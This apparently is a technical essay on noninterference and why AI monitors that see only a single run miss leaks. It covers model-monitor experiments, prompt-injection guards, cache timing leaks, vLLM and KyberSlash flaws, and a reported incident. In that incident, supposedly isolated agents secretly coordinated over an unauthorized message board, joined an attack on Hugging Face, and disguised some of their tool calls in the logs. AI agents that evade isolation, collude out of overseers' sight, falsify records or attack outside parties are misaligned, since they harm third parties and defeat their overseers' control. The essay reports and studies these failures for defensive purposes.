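Suppose half of the leaks put the wrong kind of value in the response, such as a blood type in place of an address, and the other half produce addresses that look just like those in clean sessions. The distance is 0.5 and the limit is 75%. A monitor reaches the limit by blocking values of the wrong kind and approving everything else, since it then blocks half of the leaks and approves every clean session. If it also blocked plausible addresses at random half of the time, it would block 75% of the leaks but approve only half of the clean sessions, for a score of 62.5%.

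The limit concerns statistical evidence rather than proof. Even the blood type doesn't prove a leak, but a monitor can still be right most of the time if such values are common when there is a leak and rare otherwise.

### Nine models as monitors

Xu had nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, act as monitors for a service shared by several customers. In each session, a user asks for one of 40 personal fields and the assistant states a value. The test draws two different values from a pool of four for that field and assigns one to the user and the other to another customer by coin toss. The assistant states the user's own value in a clean session and the other customer's value in a leaking session. Since each value is equally likely to be the user's, clean and leaking transcripts have the same distribution, so no monitor can do better than 50% on average.

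Some monitors also received a second run, in which the service had answered the same request with the other customer's data changed. The stated value stays the same if the session is clean and normally changes if it leaks. Some prompts added a comparison rule requiring the monitor to block the session if the value differed between the runs and approve it otherwise.

| What the monitor has | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
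|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the user's stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The bottom row covers six of the models. With two real runs and the rule, individual models scored between 70% and 100%.

The models could not accurately imagine the second run because they had no way to know what it would contain. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had already seen. Their prediction matched the real second run 1.2% of the time. That figure presumably counts only leaking sessions, since repeating the value is correct in a clean session. When the models invented a different value, the rule required them to block the session, but they did so only 15% of the time. Xu also let the models answer that they could not verify the session. This was always the right answer, but they gave it in only 12.6%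 of cases.

The second run was necessary, but most models also needed to be told how to use it. The rule only checks whether two values are equal. If the value always appeared in the same place, a few lines of ordinary code could apply the rule perfectly, so a language model is mainly useful here for finding the value when the wording changes.

#### When the leak is visible

The test can also make leaks easier to spot by taking some of the leaked values from a different kind of field. If every leaked value is of the wrong kind, the distance is 1 and a perfect score is possible. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested field's pool scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%.

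Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field, raised the average score of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models stayed near 50% on the interchangeable values, where no instruction can help. Xu concludes that most of the shortfall was not due to a lack of capability. However, the original prompt asked only whether the session was "safe to release", and a model could reasonably treat a blood type in an address field as a harmless error. The low score may therefore partly reflect a vague question. The remaining 16-point shortfall is still unexplained. Model size and capability did not predict the scores, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

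A large distance also doesn't help a monitor without information about what to look for. In a control test, the leaked value was always the same member of the field's pool. Anyone who knew that value could have detected every leak, but the models had no way to identify it and scored 49.8%.

#### An error in the first version

*The Oversight Gap* is a preprint, and its author found a serious error in an earlier version of the test, which used pairs of values written by hand. In 25 of the 28 pairs with a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so monitors could use this pattern to guess whether a transcript contained a leak. An imbalance this large would happen by chance about once in 37,000 attempts. Two language models had checked all 40 pairs and agreed that nobody could identify a leak from a single transcript.

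Xu replaced the handwritten pairs with the coin toss, which overturned three findings. For example, the average score for monitors with the stored value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%. The correction makes the 50% results more trustworthy, because they now follow from the design rather than from anyone's judgement of which values look suspicious.

### How random outputs raise the cost

If a service answers at random, two runs may differ by chance rather than because of the other customer's data. Suppose the answer is "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is $\tfrac12$ with one version of the other customer's data and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ with another. A tester runs the request $k$ times with each version and reports a leak if the two shares of "yes" answers differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

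Chance alone makes the difference between the shares vary with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$. To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester needs

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\ \ge\ \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2k}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k\ \ge\ \frac{7.7}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Detecting an influence of ten percentage points takes about 770 runs with each version, one percentage point takes 77,000, and a tenth of a point takes 7.7 million. A better test could reduce the constant 7.7, but Xu proves that the number of runs must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any test. Each run supplies evidence proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so collecting a fixed amount takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs.

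Leaks that state another customer's value outright take far fewer runs to detect. In one test, the assistant phrased its answers freely, and each run gave the other customer one of four values at random. A leak stays hidden only if all $k$ runs use the same value, which has probability $4^{1-k}$. The table compares the resulting limit with the monitors' scores.

| | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
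| Best possible score | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Monitor compares the stated value | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Monitor blocks on any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |

Blocking on any difference should have scored about 50%, because freely worded answers almost always differ and the monitor would block nearly everything. The rule did better only because six of the seven models ignored differences in wording despite their instructions. The seventh, Qwen 2.5 72B, followed the rule literally and scored 55% with two runs.

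#### Why clean runs differ

Setting a model to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) does not solve this problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 such runs of a Qwen model with the same question about Richard Feynman. They produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

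This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result and, occasionally, which word scores highest. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though it doesn't depend on what the other users wrote.

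Thinking Machines wrote arithmetic routines that keep the order of operations fixed, and with them all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the routines increased the server's running time from 26 seconds to 42. An operator can accept this slowdown to make replays comparable, but a customer can't force the operator to use the routines.

Testers who don't control the server can measure the ordinary variation and allow for it. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) develop methods for studying websites whose code the tester can't see. They prove that a secret input interferes with a public output exactly when changing that input can cause a change in the output while the other inputs stay fixed, so the statistics of ordinary experiments apply. In a study of online advertising that they review, researchers visited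 websites twice with one user profile and once with another. The difference between the two visits with the same profile showed how much the advertisements varied even when the profile didn't change.

Tschantz and colleagues recommend permutation tests, which calculate how often a random relabelling of the runs would produce a difference as large as the real one. Suppose a tester makes five runs with each version of the secret, and a phrase appears in all five runs with one version and in none with the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two labelled groups of five, and only two separate the runs this completely, so the probability of such a result by chance is $2/252$, or about 0.8%.

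The verdict of a security test can vary for irrelevant reasons. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) proposes a requirement called decision noninterference. It says that details such as the random seed for a program's hash function must not change the distribution of verdicts. A tester can check this by repeating the same case and changing only the seed.

#### Choosing what to compare

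A monitor can avoid most false alarms by comparing only the value the user asked for, but then it misses leaks elsewhere in the response. Xu tested this with responses that mentioned a second personal detail in passing.

| What the monitor compares | Leaks detected in the requested value | Leaks detected in the other detail | Clean sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
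| The whole response | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Balanced accuracy gives leaking and clean sessions equal weight, although real leaks are presumably rare. If one in 10,000 sessions leaks, a monitor that blocks 0.9% of clean sessions raises about 90 false alarms for each leak, and one that blocks 75.7% raises about 7,600.

The tradeoff depends on how much each part of the response varies. Suppose a response has 20 parts, a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and each part varies harmlessly between runs 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the monitor compares $s$ parts, its balanced accuracy is

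$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{s}{20}\times0.9^{\,s}\Big)$$

This is 52% for one part and 56% for all 20, and never exceeds 59%. If each part varied harmlessly only 0.1% of the time, comparing all 20 would give 99%. Reducing harmless variation is therefore more useful than searching for the best parts to compare. One way to reduce it is to compare the facts in a response instead of its wording, but someone first has to decide which facts matter.

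### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic if it tends to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. A model that agrees with a user who prefers remote work might give everyone the same answer, so a tester has to repeat the question while expressing the opposite opinion. Comparing the two answers has the same form as a noninterference check, with the user's opinion as the secret input and the model's answer as the public output.

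*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) uses pairs of opposing opinions to separate sycophantic answers from opinionated ones. A topic counts as sycophantic if the model agrees with both opinions more than 60% of the time, and as opinionated if its agreement rates for the two differ by more than 40 percentage points.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure the size of the effect. They ask the same questions with the user's opinion pointing one way and then the other, and calculate

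$$S=\log_{10}\frac{\Pr[\text{answer A}\mid\text{user suggests A}]}{\Pr[\text{answer A}\mid\text{user suggests not A}]}$$

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid division by zero. If a model chooses A 80% of the time when the user suggests it and 8% when the user suggests the opposite, $S$ is 1. On questions about who was at fault in personal disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, equivalent to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3.

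Bhalla and Gligorić reduced sycophancy by showing models worked examples that considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions with strongly worded opinions, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made some of them more sycophantic. A model that is writing an answer can change it so that it no longer depends on the user's opinion, but a monitor has the harder task of finding out what another system would have answered.

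Xu's monitors also could not detect sycophancy from a single transcript. They saw only answers that agreed with the user, some from a system that always told the truth and some from one that always agreed. They averaged 49.6% with one transcript, 50.2% with an imagined second run, and 83.9% with a real second run and a comparison rule. Scores varied widely between models and requirements. GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties on leaks between customers but only 50% on sycophancy, and GPT-4o fell from 99% to 89% when it received the rule. An operator would therefore have to test a monitor separately for each requirement. Xu suggests that detecting deliberate underperformance in tests also requires comparing two runs, but did not test monitors for it.

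### A calendar assistant with a purpose

Noninterference is too strict for an assistant that has to share something about private data. *Local Allow, Global Deny*, by Pandey and colleagues, gives the example of an assistant that schedules a team meeting. Its user allows it to reveal when she is free, but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free at 10 and 11. The assistant offers 10 if another slot contains an ordinary meeting, and 11 if that slot contains a confidential job interview. Both offers are reasonable, but the choice between them depends on why she is busy.

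Pandey and colleagues state the requirement with two functions. The declassification function $D$ gives the part of the private data that the assistant's purpose allows it to use, which here is whether each slot is free. The function $\alpha$ gives the part of the assistant's message that matters to the policy, such as the slots it offers and any reasons it gives. Write $p(t)$, $s(t)$ and $o(t)$ for the public input, secret input and public output of run $t$. A system with the set of runs $T$ meets the requirement if, for all $t$ and $t'$ in $T$,

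$$p(t)=p(t')\ \wedge\ D(s(t))=D(s(t'))\ \Longrightarrow\ \alpha(o(t))=\alpha(o(t'))$$

The result depends on choosing $D$ and $\alpha$ sensibly. If $\alpha$ recorded only that the assistant had sent a message, the offers of 10 and 11 would count as equal and the requirement would allow the leak.

#### Why a monitor of single runs detects no violation

If a system has only one possible run $t$, any comparison within it compares $t$ with itself. The outputs are therefore equal, so the system meets the requirement whatever $t$ is.

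A monitor that judges each run by itself and never raises a false alarm cannot flag any run, so it detects no violations. If it flagged some run $t$, it would also flag the system whose only run is $t$. That system meets the requirement, so the flag would be a false alarm.

In the calendar example, a monitor that blocked the offer of 11 would also block an assistant that offers 11 whatever the user is doing. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor makes its decisions, so using a more capable model as the monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The proof does assume that the monitor lacks information about which other runs this particular assistant can make. With an exact model of the assistant, the monitor could compute the missing run, as minion did for the toll program. But for an assistant built on a large language model, the practical way to find out what it would do with other data is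 to run it again.

#### More detail about one run

Pandey and colleagues describe a series of monitors, each able to observe more than the last. They use a solver to work out which of eight kinds of policy violation each monitor can detect in small models of an agent.

| What the monitor can also observe | Kinds of violation still undetected, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the agent's actions | 8 |
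| The user's intent | 7 |
| Labels for data and purpose | 6 |
| Where data came from | 5 |
| Consent for each action | 4 |
| Authority delegated to the agent | 3 |
| Running totals of what the agent has disclosed | 2 |
| Transfers of data between domains | 1 |
| A second run | 0 |

The numbers in the middle depend on how violations were divided into kinds. But the monitor could not detect the calendar leak until it could compare runs, however much detail it had about a single run.

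Extra detail does help when the violation lies within one run. In 22 of 60 runs of another calendar task, an agent running Qwen3-30B disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose left 20 failures in 60 runs, while one that kept a running total of what had been disclosed left none.

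#### Nine judges, shown one run or two

Pandey and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge the two calendar runs, using ten versions of the scenario three times each. When judging one action at a time, eight models never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 attempts with leaking runs, but also in 1 of 30 with harmless runs. All nine models blocked an openly forbidden action every time, so they were not approving everything.

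When given both runs together, eight models flagged the leak in all 30 attempts, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17. These results are less impressive than they look, because the published comparison doesn't include results for harmless pairs, and a judge that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

A single pair is also weaker evidence if the assistant chooses at random. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues define the requirement as statistical independence, which no finite number of runs can confirm or refute with certainty.

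They also looked for the leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, comparing runs that differed only in why the user was busy. At first they found a statistically significant difference, but when they read the messages, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their program had counted a word that happened to vary. After they corrected this, they found no leak in 80 runs. The false alarm again came from the choice of what to compare, and repeating the runs did not prevent it.

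### Which results a newer model could change

The limit based on total-variation distance, the growth with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the impossibility proof hold for any monitor that meets their assumptions. The total-variation limit implies scores near 50% on interchangeable values, so a stronger model would get the same result. It also holds for transcripts of any length if the added text doesn't depend on whether the session leaks. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, the scores with one transcript stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%.

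The other scores are specific to the models and prompts tested. Xu's monitors date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model might notice a blood type in an address field without a hint, or compare two runs correctly without a rule. In the calendar test, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, eight of the nine models flagged every leaking pair, but the task was different and lacked the harmless pairs needed for a fair comparison. With two runs and the rule, two of Xu's seven models scored lower at 64 turns than at 2, by up to 39 points. The other five kept their scores or improved.

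Both studies used artificial tasks, which makes it harder to predict scores on real traffic. Xu's test sessions contain a single personal field and leaks of a known kind. Xu also repeated the main experiment with responses from a real server program that had a known fault, though the personal values in those responses were still artificial. The monitors scored 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two runs, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule.

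### Who can make the second run

To replay a request in Xu's experiment, the tester has to change the other customer's data. An ordinary customer, like the bidder in the web auction, usually can't do this, but an operator can by using test accounts or a copy of the service. Replaying requests during live use is harder, because the replay must not send emails or make payments a second time, and changing a real customer's records would be unacceptable. Xu adds that a system able to recognize replays could behave well only during them.

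Protecting an agent from prompt injection is easier in this respect, because the input to change is a document the operator already has. *Local Allow, Global Deny* found that none of six published guards for agents compares runs, but its survey omitted several that do. *MELON* (2025) runs the agent again with the user's task replaced by a neutral one. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, something in the outside data probably caused it. *AgentSentry* (2026) combines original and masked versions of the user's request with original and cleaned versions of the outside data, and runs the agent repeatedly on each combination without letting its actions take effect.

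*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent before each tool call, keeping the user's request but rewriting the outside data to weaken any instructions in it. Each rerun starts from the same point in the agent's history as the original, so that earlier differences between the runs can't build up. AttriGuard allows the call if the agent makes much the same call in the rerun. The two calls don't have to match exactly, because the agent's wording varies from run to run.

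AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in tests with four language models. Protected agents used about twice as many tokens as unprotected ones and completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could keep adjusting their instructions succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent running Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% under the same conditions against the other defences that He and colleagues tested. AttriGuard offers no proof of security, and because it compares tool calls, it does not cover secrets that an agent reveals in an ordinary text reply.

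## Leaks found in deployed systems

Any check can miss a leak if its observation model omits something the observer can see. AttriGuard can miss leaks this way because it ignores text replies. A service can also keep one customer's data out of every other customer's replies but still reveal something about that data through how long the replies take.

### Prompt caches shared between customers

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it starts to answer. Many services store the results in a cache. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses the stored results and starts answering sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast response shows that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

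Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024. The requirement was that nothing one customer sends should affect the response times another customer sees. They had no access to the providers' servers, but they used two accounts, like the tester in the web auction, and so controlled the secret themselves. To find out whether unrelated customers shared a cache, they did the following:

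1. The first account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, between 1 and 25 times.
2. The second account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. It asks for an answer of one token and records the response time.
3. For comparison, the second account also times a completely new random prompt.
4. The testers collect 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

Response times vary with network traffic and server load, so one pair of timings proves nothing. Gu and colleagues compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of responses from step 2 that arrived within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for step 3. The test measures the largest gap between them:

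$$D=\max_t\,\big[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big]$$

With 250 timings in each group, chance alone produces a gap of at least $d$ with probability about $e^{-250d^2}$. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if this probability was below $10^{-8}$, which requires a gap of about 27 percentage points. They used a stricter limit when they ran several versions of a test.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of these, unrelated customers shared a cache. One of the seven was OpenAI, but only for an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization. This matched both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the test works. Each test of a chat model cost at most \$8.44. After the researchers told the providers about the results, at least five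 made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations.

Black-box timing tests by Gu and colleagues found caches at 8 of 17 providers, but the negative results for the other nine are weaker evidence. DeepSeek, one of those nine, did have a cache. Its responses included the number of tokens taken from the cache, and the researchers used this number to confirm that their prompts had reached it. The timings still showed no significant difference. The token counts also showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. If users had shared a cache, the counts alone would have leaked information between them.

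When OpenAI's embedding model returned a cached response, the numbers in the embedding also usually changed, by about 0.0001 or less. A customer who compared embeddings exactly might therefore have noticed the caching without measuring response times. Rounding the numbers to three decimal places would usually have hidden the change.

The leak let an attacker test a guess about how another customer's prompt began, but Gu and colleagues could not use it to reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating the measurement did not help much, because the attacker's own prompt enters the cache the first time she sends it, so a later fast response may be due to her own earlier request.

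The providers' fixes also depend on who counts as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, recreates the problem. If a gateway sends all its customers' requests under one organization's credentials, a provider that correctly separates organizations may still put those customers in the same cache.

### A cache that could confuse two prompts

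In February 2025, the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, disclosed a cache flaw that affected the content of responses rather than their timing. To look up stored work quickly, vLLM computed a hash, a number calculated from each stretch of text. If two different texts had the same hash, the program could answer one prompt using work it had stored for the other. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, describes the result as interference with later responses. This violated the requirement that one person's prompt should not affect the answer to another's, and an observer needed only the text of the answers to see the effect.

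Random testing would probably not have found this flaw. vLLM (2025) estimated that, for a typical cache, two texts would collide by accident about once in a trillion requests. At a thousand requests a second, a tester would wait about 32 years for one collision. But like the trigger program, the flaw was much more dangerous if someone chose the inputs. A change in Python 3.12 had made the hashes more predictable, so a person who understood the code could deliberately look for a collision. vLLM fixed this in version 0.7.2 by starting each hash calculation from a value that changes every time the program runs.

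vLLM credits the report to a user called kexinoh. NVD's record does not explain how kexinoh found the flaw, so the case can't be counted as a success for any particular method. But the explanation of the flaw relies on the source code of both vLLM and Python, which makes the code a more likely starting point than the program's responses.

vLLM rated the flaw as low in severity, with a small effect on integrity and none on confidentiality. Xu used the same cache code for the server test in the previous section and treated the result as a leak between customers.

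A second vLLM flaw, disclosed in May 2025, was a timing leak. The vLLM project measured how well response times separated cached prompts from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.571 for a short shared beginning, barely better than guessing, and 0.99 for a beginning of eight tokens. Timing tests could therefore find this leak easily, though they were unsuited to finding the first one.

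### Two ways to check cryptographic code for timing leaks

Cryptographic software is usually required to run for a time that doesn't depend on the secret key. A tester can check this statistically, as Gu and colleagues did, by timing many runs with different keys and comparing the results. She doesn't need to know what might cause a difference, because the measured time reflects everything the processor does. However, her result applies only to the inputs, processor type and compiled version of the program that she tested.

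An instrumented check looks for the causes of timing differences instead of measuring time. Valgrind, a tool that monitors each instruction as a program runs, can track every value computed from uninitialized memory. Adam Langley's ctgrind used this feature to track secrets by marking the secret key as uninitialized. Valgrind then warns if the key affects which branch the program takes or which memory address it uses, since both can change the running time. This form of label tracking can find a problem in a single run, but only if the cause is one it checks for.

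### KyberSlash

Kyber is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST has standardized it as ML-KEM. The authors of its official reference code had carefully avoided branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets. But Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, describe two timing leaks in that code, both due to division. In the first, KyberSlash1, the program turns a secret number $t$ into one bit of a message by calculating

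$$\left\lfloor\frac{2t+1664}{3329}\right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

Many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, so the running time can depend on $t$. Compilers often avoid this by replacing division by a fixed number with a multiplication, which usually takes the same time for all inputs. But gcc, a common compiler, generally keeps the division when it is set to make the program as small as possible, and the same source code then leaks. A programmer who looked only at a compiled version that uses multiplication could reasonably conclude that the code was safe.

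#### Who found it

Goutam Tamvada, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Franziskus Kiefer first noticed KyberSlash1 while they were writing a formally verified version of Kyber in Rust. They translated the program into F\*, a language for proofs, and labelled its values as secret or public. Their type checker did not allow division of secret values, so it flagged the division immediately. According to Bernstein and colleagues' timeline, the maintainer of the official code removed the division on 1 December 2023.

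Daniel J. Bernstein found the problem independently while analysing code that design teams had submitted to SUPERCOP, a collection of cryptographic software, and announced it on 15 December. On 30 December, Prasanna Ravi and Matthias Kannwischer announced that other divisions in the code also used secret values. Bernstein proposed calling these KyberSlash2 the same day, in the mailing-list thread *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* (2023).

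The maintainer had asked whether the division time really varied on any processor for the numbers Kyber uses. Bernstein replied with examples, and on 30 December he published a demonstration that recovered the full secret key in two of three attempts. In later experiments, Bernstein and colleagues recovered keys through KyberSlash2 with 24,576 timed decryptions on one processor and 36.9 million on another, 1,500 times as many. Detecting a timing difference should take fewer measurements than recovering a key, but a statistical test could still easily find the leak on the first processor and miss it on the second.

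#### What the checks missed

| Check | Operations it forbids on secrets | KyberSlash1 | KyberSlash2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valgrind before the change | branches, memory addresses | cannot detect | cannot detect |
| F\* type checker, first labels | branches, memory addresses, division | detected | missed |
| F\* type checker, corrected labels | branches, memory addresses, division | detected | detected |
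| Valgrind after the change | branches, memory addresses, division | detected | detected |

The original Valgrind check tracked secrets correctly, but its observation model did not include the time a division takes. Paul Kocher's 1996 paper on timing attacks had already listed division as a possible source of leaks. Tee Kiah Chia extended Valgrind to warn when a program divides a secret, and the new version found all the KyberSlash divisions in a compiled version that contained them.

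The type checker missed KyberSlash2, even though its rules already covered division, because the researchers had labelled Kyber's encrypted messages as public. That label is correct for a message sent over a network. During decryption, however, the program encrypts the result again to check that the original message was valid, and this second encrypted message can reveal information about the secret key. Once the researchers corrected the label, the type checker flagged the remaining divisions.

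Bernstein and colleagues also ran the extended Valgrind check on more than 1,000 cryptographic programs in under an hour and a half. It found similar divisions in New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber, but only when gcc optimized the code for size. In a larger run, it flagged 556 lines of code in 139 programs. These are only possible leaks, since a secret can enter a division without causing a measurable difference.

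Valgrind checks the compiled program but covers only the paths that a run takes, so a different compiler setting or input could still expose a leak. The F\* check covers every path in the source code but not the changes a compiler makes. Timing can also depend on factors outside both observation models. For example, many processors adjust their clock speed according to their power use, which can depend on the data.

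### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

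The requirement was that one agent's activity should not influence another's. The observers were the agents themselves. The exchange was visible in internal records, but individual agents' final answers would not have shown who had communicated with whom.

#### What the records contained

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. By matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct how the agents divided their work.

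The investigators estimated how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and the investigators believe this was a small share of the total.

The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made some tool calls look like different ones. All the cases METR found were small experiments, easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more successful tampering. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that this model made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

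Logging did not lead to quick detection. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier signs. An internal team had seen an agent use a message board in May. On 27 June, while responding to an alert, staff linked suspicious activity to another improvised board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked some of the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began a new exchange by another route, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

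#### Messages and influence

If the trace of a test includes everything that agents write to a shared channel, "no agent sent a message" is a trace property:

$$\{\,t\mid \neg\exists i:\ \mathit{message}(t[i])\,\}$$

One logged message proves a violation, but someone has to decide which entries count as messages. The copied storage area held about 20 million entries, and 1.2 million of them carried the marking that agents used for messages. METR examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found that they did not look like intentional communication.

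"No agent influenced another" is a hyperproperty, and even a complete log of a single test is not enough to check it, because the log doesn't show how the other agents would have acted if one had behaved differently. The requirement holds only if they would still have acted in the same way, or with the same probabilities if they choose at random.

METR nevertheless has strong evidence that the agents influenced one another. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent, and METR quotes reasoning in which agents respond to what they had read. But many of the agents ran on the same model and had the same kind of impossible task, so some might have tried the same approach independently. To measure the effect of one message, an investigator would have to restart the agent from the same point without that message, and repeat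 this many times because the agent's choices are random.

Agents can also influence each other without sending messages. METR reports that agents could notice other agents' ordinary activity on a shared service before any deliberate communication began. Heavy use by some agents also caused the outage in early July, which would have affected every other agent that needed the service. A log with no messages would therefore not have proved that the agents were isolated.

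### Leaks that nobody found

No method's success rate can be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many leaks each method missed. If timing tests have found seven shared caches, there may be eight in total or a hundred. The audit's figure of 7 in 17 is the share of providers where the test detected sharing, not the share of leaks it detected. DeepSeek's cache is listed in the audit's results as undetected only because another source showed that it existed.

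The published cases also depend on where people looked. Researchers examined Kyber closely because it was about to become a standard, and two groups studied its code at about the same time. The exchange between OpenAI's agents became known after an attack on another company. A similar exchange with no outside victim might have received less attention.

Hriţcu and colleagues could calculate a detection rate for their label-tracker tests because they had planted the faults and knew how many there were. An operator could also plant faults in a copy of a deployed service, for example by making two test accounts share a cache, and ask auditors to find them. The auditors' detection rate would apply to leaks that resemble the planted ones.
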